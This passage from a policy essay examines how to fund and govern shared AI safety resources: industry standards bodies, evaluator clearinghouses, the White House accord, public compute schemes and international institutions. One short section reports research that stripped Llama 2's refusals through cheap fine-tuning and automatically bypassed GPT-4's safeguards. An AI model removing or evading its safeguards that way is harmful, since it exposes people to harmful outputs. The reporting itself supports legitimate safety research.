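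In July, the proposal seemed likely to get government backing. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with oversight by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

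Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then planned their own body. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the body's provisional name and adds that the working group had considered several well-known people as chief executive. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

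Meta will probably not join the standards body, at least at first. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised Trump against the idea. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chinese developers have no obvious reason to join a body that three American competitors control.

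Gomez has an interest in the matter, but so do the founders, who could write standards that suit their own models or make certification so expensive that only large companies could afford it. Hassabis' version offered some protection because it exempted models below the frontier and included federal oversight. The plan without oversight loses much of that protection. It also loses the route to compulsory membership, since a private body cannot stop Meta from releasing a model.

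### What FINRA and INPO show

FINRA can make firms pay their share, a power the Standards Authority lacks. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private nonprofit that makes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation and licenses people in the industry. Members' fees pay for it. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, so a broker that won't pay has to leave the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

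This solves the problem of non-payment but not that of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those it regulates. Kahn collects complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren says that it favours the brokers who fund it over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional fine of several million dollars cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

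As a safeguard, public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Nguyen and colleagues note that this safeguard may weaken over time as the public members acquire their own conflicts of interest. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA, as a private body, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that wanted to keep companies out of the market would need similar government supervision.

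The US nuclear power industry uses a different model. Operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every US company that runs commercial reactors belongs to it. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO also studies equipment failures and near misses and shares the lessons with all its members. It doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives find out how their plants compare with everyone else's.

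Members have a strong financial reason to care about one another's safety. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires each site to carry $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

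Suppose four AI developers had a similar rule and split the cost of any member's accident equally, and an accident would cost $8 billion. If one developer adopts a safeguard that lowers its yearly risk by one percentage point, the expected saving is $80 million a year, or $20 million for each of the four. The other three now have a reason to pay for its safeguards or to insist on inspections. But the developer itself also saves only $20 million, instead of the $80 million it would have saved without the agreement. Shared liability without inspections could therefore make each developer more careless.

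Joseph Rees concludes in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that peer pressure within INPO worked partly because members feared the public regulator. He describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment, and senior executives left.

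AI developers would also find it harder to be candid with their peers than utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities sold power in separate regions at regulated prices, so an engineer from another company posed no commercial threat, but an Anthropic engineer inspecting OpenAI's unreleased model would pose one. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem, but the Standards Authority would first have to find or train enough of them.

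### A clearinghouse for evaluators

Independent evaluators already exist, but many are small. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that they can become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. This dependence gives them a reason to be lenient, as it did for the factory auditors in Gujarat before the regulator began assigning them and paying them from a central pool.

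The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposes much the same remedy for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit evaluators against minimum standards and oversee them. It would collect fees from developers to support evaluators, including new ones. It would also decide which evaluator examined which model, so developers could no longer choose the most lenient one.

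The Federation prefers this to testing by the government partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Private evaluators would do the technical work, so a change of president would affect it less. But the clearinghouse would still be a federal body, and a White House that wanted lenient results could try to influence accreditation or assignments. The White House would at least have to influence many evaluators instead of one small centre.

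The arrangement is weak because developers could choose whether to pay. Suppose five developers share a fixed cost of $50 million a year, and each values a credible evaluation at $14 million. If all five take part, each pays $10 million and gains. If one leaves, the others pay $12.5 million each and still gain. If two leave, the remaining three would have to pay about $16.7 million each, so they would leave as well.

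Careful developers may also join before careless ones, in which case the money would go to testing the models that least need it. A compulsory fee avoids this problem in the auditing of public companies. After the Enron scandal, Congress created an independent board to inspect the firms that audit public companies, funded mainly by a fee on those companies based on their market value. Congress could charge large AI developers in the same way, which would give the clearinghouse a stable income and no reason to fear losing a customer.

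Accreditation and assignment also reduce duplicated work. Developers could stop answering similar questions from several testers if all the testers accepted the same evidence. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports a related project, Appia, whose open specifications would let outside assessors produce evidence that others could reuse. The clearinghouse could adopt such specifications. But evaluators can reuse evidence only if it is published or at least shared between them, and developers that pay voluntarily have some power to refuse both.

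### The White House accord

The day after the clearinghouse proposal appeared, Trump signed a much lighter agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the agreement's formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though it is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

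Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
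- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Under the accord's four layers, though, each company mostly polices itself. The layers create no common fund or pool of auditors, and the accord imposes no new legal requirements. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

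Most of the spending under the accord will therefore buy private goods. If all six companies hire auditors to look for the same weakness, they pay for six searches, and each may keep its findings private. The exception is a promise to meet regularly and agree on standards and best practices. These could help companies that never signed, if the signatories publish them.

The accord's advantage is that it includes Meta, which is unlikely to join the Standards Authority soon. This fits the treaty models, in which commitments that require little attract more members. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord a positive step that leaves questions open. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The text mentions possible future laws, so Congress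 could later make its external audit mandatory and decide who chooses the auditor.

### Comparing the arrangements

| | Who pays | Who must take part | Who sees the results | Who could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute and network | Taxpayers in each country | Nobody | Often the public, sometimes without the models' names | Developers that can withdraw access |
| CAISSI | US taxpayers | Nobody | The government and the developer | The White House |
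| Standards Authority (planned) | Its members | Nobody | Not yet settled | Its founders |
| Clearinghouse (proposed) | Developers that opt in | Nobody | Not yet settled | Developers that threaten to leave; the White House |
| White House accord | Each company, for its own audit | Nobody | The company and its board | The company under audit |
| FINRA | Brokers | Nearly all firms that serve the public | The public sees disciplinary records | Large brokers |
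| INPO | Nuclear operators | All operators, in practice | Members and insurers | The industry as a whole |

None of the five AI arrangements requires anyone to take part. This matters more for tests of unreleased models, which need each developer's consent, than for tools such as Inspect, which Britain can supply by itself. If a developer refuses, a body can publish excellent testing methods and still learn nothing about a model that later causes a disaster.

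Of the three ways to organise testing, the clearinghouse has the best design in theory, because it separates the company that pays from the evaluator that judges. Its main defect is that the fee is opt-in, which Congress could fix by law. The British institute has done the most so far to supply something everyone can use. The Standards Authority may raise more money than either, but it lacks compulsory membership and outside oversight, so it has the same conflict of interest as FINRA with little of its power.

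Industry money need not lead to capture if there are limits on what it funds. Nguyen and colleagues would let developers fund shared testing infrastructure, such as software and computing, but only neutral money would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. Institutions with a public purpose would run the evaluations. A single multi-year agreement would cover both funding and model access, so a developer that wanted to withdraw either one after an unwelcome result would have to break a contract in public.

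## Shared computing power

Developers could pay for shared computing power, as they could for shared test software, without getting to decide what counts as safe. But a pool of chips is easier to misuse than free software such as Inspect, because any computing time one team uses is unavailable to the others.

### Two forms of free-riding

Members of a computing pool can free-ride by paying too little into it, as they can with a research fund. They can also free-ride by using computing time for work that benefits only themselves, or by using more time than the work needs. A startup that trains its own product on chips meant for safety research uses up part of the pool and gives other members nothing in return.

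The National Research Platform is a network of computers that US research institutions share. According to its page on *Reservations*, many of the jobs users were running on A100 chips did not need such powerful hardware, so the operators limited use of the chips. Groups that had contributed A100s kept unrestricted access. This exemption gives institutions a reason to contribute, but it also leaves contributors free to waste the chips.

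Restraint is less useful with shared computing power than in a fishery, because uncaught fish can breed, while an unused chip-hour (one chip running for one hour) is lost. An operator therefore has to prevent idle chips as well as wasteful jobs, and strict limits on use can leave more chips idle.

### Queues, prices, reviews and quotas

Suppose a free cluster supplies 100 chip-hours a day to three teams. A safety team wants 60 hours, each worth $8 in total to the people who will use its findings. A startup wants 80 hours to improve its product, each worth $4 to the startup alone. A careless team wants 60 hours for an experiment that tries far more settings than it needs, so each hour is worth $1.

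Together the teams ask for 200 hours a day, and the backlog grows by 100 hours a day. After ten days, a new job has to wait ten more days to run. If the cluster runs jobs in the order they arrive, each team gets half of what it asks for, so each can get more by asking for more. If the startup doubled its request to 160 hours, its share would rise from 40 hours a day to 57, and the safety team's would fall from 30 to 21.

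The table compares other ways to allocate the same 100 hours, assuming the safety team can pay $2 an hour from its own budget.

| | Safety team | Startup | Careless team | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free queue | 30 | 40 | 30 | $430 |
| Equal quotas | 33 | 33 | 33 | $433 |
| Price, no grants | 20 | 80 | 0 | $480 |
| Peer review without errors | 60 | 40 | 0 | $640 |
| Price, with a grant for the safety team | 60 | 40 | 0 | $640 |

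Charging for access excludes the careless team, but it leaves the safety team with only 20 hours because most of the people who benefit from its work don't pay. Reviewers could correct this if they judged every proposal accurately, but they will make mistakes. Equal quotas achieve little more than the queue, but they are quick to apply and the startup gains nothing by exaggerating its needs.

A central body can also charge for computing time and give the safety team a grant to bid with. The price then rises to $4 an hour. The safety team pays $240 a day, which returns to the body, and the startup pays $160, which the body can spend on more chips. This deals with both forms of free-riding, as long as the body gives grants to the right teams.

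Real schemes mix these methods. The UK's AI Research Resource, a small group of publicly funded supercomputers, uses quotas for small requests. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, first-time users can get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months and small companies up to 20,000.

Larger requests go to review. *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, describes a call for projects needing 50,000 to 150,000 chip-hours. Applicants reviewed about five of one another's proposals each. The best proposals had priority, and a partial lottery could decide among the next best. Reviewing also has a free-rider problem, since every applicant wants careful reviews but would rather someone else wrote them. UKRI addressed this by rejecting the proposal of anyone who missed the reviewing deadline.

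Large companies are more often charged for computing power. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, is free for small AI companies working on new products, while other industrial users can pay for what they use. It approves requests for up to 50,000 chip-hours within four working days, which suits a team that needs to investigate a new model quickly.

### The public schemes

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. It connects researchers with computing, data and models from government and private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the NSF is now making it permanent, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026).

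NSF reported that by September 2026 the resource had supported more than 800 projects and had over 25 private partners. NSF budgeted $35 million for a centre to run it, but this pays mainly for coordination, training and a shared portal. The partners still provide the computing, and those that contribute voluntarily can give less when they need the chips for their own products. The pilot's first call for projects concentrated on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Later calls were broader, and the September announcement gives no figure for the share devoted to safety.

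Britain's scheme relies more on public money. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In its first year it supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, and every call for access was oversubscribed, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) commits over £1 billion to expanding the scheme's total computing power twentyfold by 2030.

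Safety was one of Isambard-AI's original purposes. The University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description* says the grant supports research on reducing frontier risks, "particularly AI safety". The roadmap also promises the AI Security Institute its own share of the computing power but doesn't specify the amount. But UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, a 2026 call offering up to 1.4 million chip-hours per project, does not include safety among its six priority areas, which include nuclear fusion and materials science. Safety researchers could still try to qualify under the broadest area, AI-driven research and scientific discovery.

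The EU buys supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU, individual countries and industry groups. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) puts its budget for 2021 to 2027 at around €7 billion. The EU supplies €3 billion, the participating countries a similar amount and private members €900 million. About €2.1 billion of the total is for AI.

In July 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) counted 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with data and expert help, and 13 smaller "antennas". They offer free support to startups and other small companies. The EU's share of computing time goes to users in member states and in countries associated with its research or digital programmes. This prevents most outside governments from using the machines without paying. However, a startup inside the EU can use them for purely private work, because supporting startups is one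 of the scheme's aims.

### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The Center for AI Safety's cluster is far smaller than these schemes but is reserved entirely for safety research. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them in 2024. Those figures predate the cut from 256 chips to 80, so they don't show how much work the present cluster can support.

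In a 2023 survey of the cluster's users, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would not have been possible at the same scale without it. The rest said it had greatly sped up their work. These answers suggest that the cluster mostly adds research instead of replacing work that others would have funded, although people tend to speak well of a free service.

A scheme that shares computing power for safety research still has to decide which projects qualify. The Center for AI Safety lists research on detecting Android malware among the projects it has supported, which is useful security work but not closely related to making AI models safer. Its researchers also found that scores on most AI safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities. A team could therefore use computing time granted for safety research and mainly produce a more capable model.

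### What each scale allows

A lot of safety research needs only a small cluster because it is done on models that somebody else has already trained. Researchers using the Center's cluster built a lie detector that asks a model unrelated follow-up questions after a suspected lie. Others spent a few hundred dollars training Meta's Llama 2 further, after which it refused less than 1% of harmful instructions. A third team found an automatic way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other systems.

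Larger models are harder to study. The cluster has ten servers, each with eight chips and 640 gigabytes of chip memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter, just loading it would require at least two of the ten servers.

Training a frontier model from scratch is out of reach. The table estimates how long each machine would need for 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, if it did nothing else and ran at 40% of its top speed. The figures for JUPITER, a German supercomputer in the EuroHPC programme, and for xAI's cluster use chip counts from Bas and Acelas.

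| | Chips | Chip-hours per year | Time for 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 80 A100 | 0.7 million | 32 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 GH200 | 48 million | 54 days |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 GH200 | 210 million | 12 days |
| xAI's Memphis cluster in 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 876 million | 3 days |

No public project gets a whole machine for that long. The largest award in the 2026 UK call, 1.4 million chip-hours, is enough for about a fifth of the 10²⁵ operations. xAI's cluster could supply the same number of chip-hours in 14 hours. A safety team with such an award could train medium-sized models from scratch to test, for example, how removing dangerous material from the training data affects them, but it could not check whether the result holds for the largest models.

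The gap is also likely to widen. The UK government expects demand for computing at the frontier to grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade. If it does, a resource that grows twentyfold will be 500 times smaller relative to the frontier than it is now.

More chips would not give researchers access to closed models either, so Schmidt Sciences offered its grantees access to OpenAI's models as well as the Center's cluster. Its first 27 safety projects could therefore test some leading commercial models, but this kind of access does not normally let researchers examine a model's internal workings.

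### Ostrom's rules

In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom identified eight features common among fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without ruining them. The UK AI Research Resource has some of these features, judging by its access rules and UKRI's call for larger projects.

| Ostrom's rule | The UK resource | Met? |
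|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it | Yes |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match benefits to contributions | Quotas vary with the type of user and project, but users pay nothing | Partly |
| Users help to make the rules | Applicants judge one another, but officials set the rules and make the final decision | Mostly not |
| Monitoring | New users go through a trial period before they get their full award | Partly |
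| Graduated penalties | A late review means automatic rejection | No |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | The call gives an address for help but describes no appeal | Doubtful |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | The government can pause anyone's access for urgent national needs | Mostly not |
| Several layers of management | Universities run the machines and the government sets priorities | Partly |

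Under the monitoring rule, new users must prove that their plans are feasible and can be scaled up before they get their full award. UKRI's example of proof is that a project has used at least 10,000 chip-hours. This is a serious weakness, because a careless team would pass that test sooner than a careful one. The test helps to prevent idle chips, but asking whether a job needs the chips it is using, as the National Research Platform does, is a better way to detect waste.

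An operator could easily improve penalties by warning a wasteful user first, then reducing the user's quota, and suspending access only after repeated waste. Ostrom found that small initial penalties worked well partly because honest users sometimes break rules by mistake.

The resource can probably survive without meeting all eight conditions, because the government owns the chips and can lock anyone out. Ostrom's fishers and farmers had to restrain one another over many years, often with little help from the state. Most computing awards last a year or less, so users have less time to build trust or a reputation, and the operator has to do more of the monitoring itself.

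### What a central body adds

Pooling is most valuable when teams need many chips for a short time. Suppose ten teams each need 80 chips for five weeks a year. If each team bought its own, they would need 800 chips in total, which would sit idle for the other 47 weeks. If they took turns, 80 chips would be enough. The saving shrinks if they all want the chips just before the same conference deadline, so the central body also has to persuade some of them to wait.

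A large purchase also spreads the cost of buildings, power and specialist staff. If Isambard-AI's £225 million covers five years of operation, each chip-hour used costs about 94 pence when the machine runs constantly, but almost twice that if half the chips are idle.

A central body can simplify applications too. The UK roadmap describes a public system split between scientific disciplines, which many industry users struggled to navigate. It promises a single portal for the AI Research Resource. NSF's new centre will run a similar portal for its American counterpart.

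Tests of dangerous capabilities need secure facilities, which are harder for small teams to provide for themselves. For this reason, the UK plan would give the AI Security Institute computing inside "trusted environments". Several countries would find it harder to share such a facility. Each government might want to keep its most sensitive tests on its own machines because of the risk of tampering that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

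### Where a central body fails

Public computing projects often take too long. Isambard-AI's main system was due to be working by the end of September 2024, but it opened to general users only in August 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The university considers this fast for public infrastructure, and it probably is, but xAI built its Memphis cluster, which has 18 times as many chips, in about four months.

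A public machine's capacity may stay fixed after it starts running, while the frontier advances. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) reported that each of the two British machines had the same number of chips in April 2026 as in July 2025. Cambridge has since acquired a newer machine, Zenith. The 2025 roadmap warned that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. A body that raises money for one large purchase but has no budget for replacements will soon be allocating time on obsolete chips.

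National industry may compete even more strongly for computing time. British projects must aim to benefit the UK, a test that undervalues safety research because many of its benefits go to other countries. The government's Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, has its own guaranteed share of the computing. In a call for university researchers, the government listed the unit's priorities as fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. These may all be good uses of public chips, but with such priorities a government can greatly expand shared computing without expanding shared safety resources.

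Reserving computing time for safety would prevent some of this. Bas and Acelas recommend giving the EU's AI Office its own computing time to use at its discretion for research on evaluating frontier models. Even a tenth of one national machine, Isambard-AI, would supply about 4.8 million chip-hours a year. That is nearly seven times as many as the Center for AI Safety's whole cluster supplies, on chips about three times as fast.

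The body could then require free users of the reserved time to publish their results, unless publication would be dangerous, and charge users who want to keep their results private. A university that can't afford chips could contribute its findings instead.

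## One body or several, national or international

A government that reserves chips for safety research pays the full cost, although many of the people who benefit from the published findings live abroad. Suppose a research programme would cost Britain £50 million a year and be worth £20 million to people in Britain and £200 million to people elsewhere. A government that counted only the benefits at home would reject it. An international body that counted everyone's benefits would fund it, but states would first have to agree to create that body and pay for it.

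### What each level can do

A national body can tax companies, inspect their offices and fine them, and courts will enforce its orders. Few international organisations can do any of this. But a national body has little reason to consider risks abroad, so it might let a developer sell a model overseas that it would judge too dangerous to sell at home.

A national body also suffers from leakage, because developers can move abroad to avoid its rules. If a levy costs a developer $50 million a year and moving would cost it $200 million once, the move pays for itself in four years. The amount of leakage depends on what triggers the rule. A developer that sells in the EU cannot escape the AI Act by moving its headquarters, but a licence for large training runs would apply only to runs inside the country that requires it. However, rules triggered by sales can't easily reach a model that a foreign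 developer trains and then uses only inside the company. Because the United States hosts most of the leading developers, either kind of US rule would cover them.

An international body can take account of benefits and risks in every member state and leave developers fewer places to move to. But it usually depends on consent, which is why treaties that don't exclude non-members from their benefits stay small, and why large members can fall behind on their dues. The EU is an exception because its members agreed by treaty to be bound by common laws. Most of these laws pass by a weighted majority, so an outvoted government still has to obey them. No government has persuaded the United States and China to accept a worldwide AI body with that much power.

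### Oates's theorem

The economist Wallace Oates set out the standard case for the lower level of government in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. His decentralisation theorem concerns a public good that benefits only the people in the area that provides it and costs the same whether local or central government provides it. If each local government chooses the best amount for its own area, the result is at least as good as when a central government sets one amount for every area. People in different areas want different amounts, so a uniform amount gives some of them too much and others too little.

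The theorem assumes that benefits stay inside the area. Suppose two countries test AI models, and running n tests costs a country n²/2 million dollars, so each further test costs more than the last. A test is worth $10 million to the first country, which uses AI heavily, and $4 million to the second. If each country decides for itself, the first runs 10 tests and the second runs 4. If no benefit crosses the border, a central body that has to set the same number for both would choose 7.

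Now suppose each test also gives the other country a share of the value it would get from running a test itself. The table shows the two countries' combined net gain in millions of dollars.

| Share that crosses the border | Each country decides | One level for both | The best level for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58 | 49 | 58 |
| 25% | 78 | 77 | 82 |
| 50% | 98 | 110 | 113 |
| 100% | 138 | 196 | 196 |

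Local decisions are better until the share reaches about 28%. Above that, even a crude uniform rule does better, because each country acting alone ignores how much its tests benefit the other country.

The share of a safety resource that is useful in other countries varies. It is close to 100% for a published method that any developer can use, or for a test of whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. It is much lower for a test of whether a chatbot gives correct advice about one country's tax law. An international body should therefore pay for the first two, and national bodies can pay for the third.

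The last column suggests that a central body could do better still by setting a different level for each country. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate explained in a 2003 paper why this may not happen. When representatives of several areas decide together and all the areas share the cost, each wants more of the money spent at home, and a majority can favour its own areas. An international testing fund could finance laboratories in the countries with the most votes instead of those best placed to run them.

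Oates's theorem also assumes that a central body has no cost advantage. A secure testing facility may cost almost as much for one country as for five, so sharing it could make sense even if each country's results were useful only to that country.

Blomquist and colleagues argue for a "local first" approach, in which governments deal with what they can at home and turn to international bodies for the rest. This is practical because national institutes and laws already exist, and a government with its own testers has something to contribute to a joint programme. But each government judges for itself what it can leave to others. A country that relies on British tests may truthfully report that it has no unmet need at home. Local first therefore works best when governments agree which resources are shared before each builds a system that suits only itself.

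### What an international body might do

"An international AI body" can mean very different organisations. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, the 2023 paper that proposed a Safety Project, also describes three other bodies and compares them with older institutions.

| Proposed body | Task | Older examples | What members would have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on about risks and opportunities | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Scientists' time |
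| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Aviation and nuclear agencies | Access to regulators and companies |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Money or technology |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research | CERN | Money, chips and models |

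In a 2023 literature review, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos identified seven types of international AI institution. Their purposes are scientific consensus, political agreement on norms, coordination of national policies, enforcement of restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and wider access.

Shared research and enforcement need different members. Five rich countries could run a good research project, and everyone else could read the results. An organisation that enforces limits on dangerous training runs needs as members all the countries with enough chips to carry one out. If one organisation did both, the research might have to wait until every reluctant state had joined. Separate agreements let the research start sooner, but negotiators then can't offer a state research money in return for accepting inspections.

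### One safety body or several

A single body avoids paying for the same test twice, can buy chips and secure buildings on a larger scale, and lets developers negotiate access to their models only once. It also prevents free-riding between bodies. If two international funds both support research into detecting deception, each has a reason to leave the expensive experiments to the other, and their donors can point to either fund as proof that somebody is already paying.

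But if a single body makes a mistake, no other body is there to catch it. Suppose one tester with the whole budget misses 10% of dangerous models, while two testers with half the budget each miss 20%. If their mistakes are independent and a warning from either is enough, only 4% of dangerous models get past both. If they run the same tests and make the same mistakes, 20% get past, twice as many as with the single tester. Two independent testers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of safe models, almost 10% of safe models will get at least one warning.

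Several testers are therefore worth having when they use different methods. A central body could give a second team a grant to look for dangerous capabilities using methods the first team has not tried. This is much cheaper than duplicating the whole organisation.

Having several bodies also makes capture harder, but only if each can act without the others' agreement or if someone other than the developers assigns the work. Otherwise developers will tend to choose the most lenient body, which is also the problem with the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill.

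Elinor Ostrom, whose rules for fisheries and forests also fit some computing schemes, called an arrangement polycentric when several authorities at different levels each make rules with considerable independence. Some of her evidence came from a study in which she and her colleagues compared police services in 80 American metropolitan areas. Small and medium-sized departments generally did better than large ones at patrolling and answering calls in similar neighbourhoods, while larger units had an advantage in services such as crime laboratories and radio dispatch. The best results came from areas with many patrol services and few laboratories.

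AI safety has a similar division. Computing clusters and secure facilities are like the crime laboratory, because they are expensive and many teams can take turns using them. Research teams and evaluators are more like patrols, because they benefit from different approaches and local knowledge. One body could own the facilities and let many independent groups use them.

In a 2010 paper on climate change, Ostrom argued that people should not wait for a global treaty, because smaller efforts often bring local benefits and build the trust that larger agreements need. For example, a city that burns less fossil fuel also gets cleaner air. She acknowledged that acting at many levels has disadvantages, including leakage of emissions to other places, inconsistent policies, poor certification, people gaming the rules, and free-riding. Her argument is stronger for safety work that improves a developer's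 own product than for containment, where carelessness in one place can cause harm however careful everyone else is.

### A single safety body is not a single developer

Some people object to centralisation because they fear it would give too much power to whoever controls the most advanced AI. In 2024 Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, examined a version of this objection when it asked whether there should be just one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

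A merger would end racing between Western companies, but in Forethought's view it might also intensify the race with China. A government-backed project could get better protection against spies, but it would be a more attractive target. The group's main concern was that a merger would concentrate power. When several companies have comparable models, each limits what the others can do, and the government can't control all of the technology through one management. A single project would remove these checks. The group tentatively opposed centralising, although it thought that making either outcome safer might matter more than choosing between them.

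A body that gives research grants or runs a computing cluster cannot order a company to do anything or use a frontier model to gain an advantage over other institutions. This would be true of the Alignment Project even if it had ten times as much money. Objections to a single developer therefore apply only weakly to a single research fund.

The arguments against a single body apply more strongly when it holds unreleased models, decides who gets chips or can block a release. A government could use such a body to punish a company it disliked. The danger grows if the body also pays for outside research, because the researchers best qualified to criticise its decisions would depend on it for money. Separating these functions would cost little. One organisation could fund research and tools while another decided whether to block a model, with a court able to review the decision.

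Pooling money for tests and research doesn't require a merger, though a merger might do more to reduce racing than any safety body could.

### How aviation divides the work

Civil aviation combines international standards with national enforcement. The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that now has 193 member states. ICAO adopts standards for pilots' licences, aircraft and air traffic control, but leaves it to national authorities to license pilots and ground aircraft. The convention requires each authority to recognise another state's certificates if they meet the international minimum. A member that departs from a standard must notify ICAO.

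This saves a lot of duplicated work, but it also lets a country run a weak authority and rely on others to keep aviation safe. ICAO therefore audits the national authorities. The stronger penalty for falling short of ICAO's international standards comes from one large market, the United States, which has assessed other countries' authorities against them since 1992. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in 2023.

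Aviation has also dealt with free-riding on shared facilities. Aircraft crossing the North Atlantic need weather reports and navigation services from Greenland and Iceland, though few of the passengers come from either place. Other states took on nearly all of the cost under two 1956 agreements that ICAO administers, and airlines now cover it through a charge for each crossing. Denmark and Iceland therefore no longer have a reason to provide too little of the service.

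The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, illustrate the weakness of relying on one authority and the value of having others. The US regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, and many other authorities had largely accepted the result. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

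Under a similar system for AI, an international body would set minimum tests and audit national regulators, and each regulator would test the models developed in its country. Other countries would accept the results. Robert Trager's certification scheme works much like this, but uses trade restrictions where aviation uses landing rights. Shared testing facilities could charge developers for each model they examined, as the North Atlantic aviation services charge for each crossing.

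The comparison with aviation has limits. ICAO usually takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. Aircraft also have to land where inspectors can check them, while a developer can use a dangerous model inside its own company without asking any foreign regulator. Airlines want one another to be safe because every crash frightens passengers. AI developers share some of that interest, but a state that thinks it is in a race may prefer a fast regulator to a strict one.

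### The United States and China

The US government has opposed international authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The administration mainly objects that global rules could slow innovation and give rival governments influence over American companies. The United States can also regulate most of the leading developers by itself, so it has less to gain from a treaty than countries that host none.

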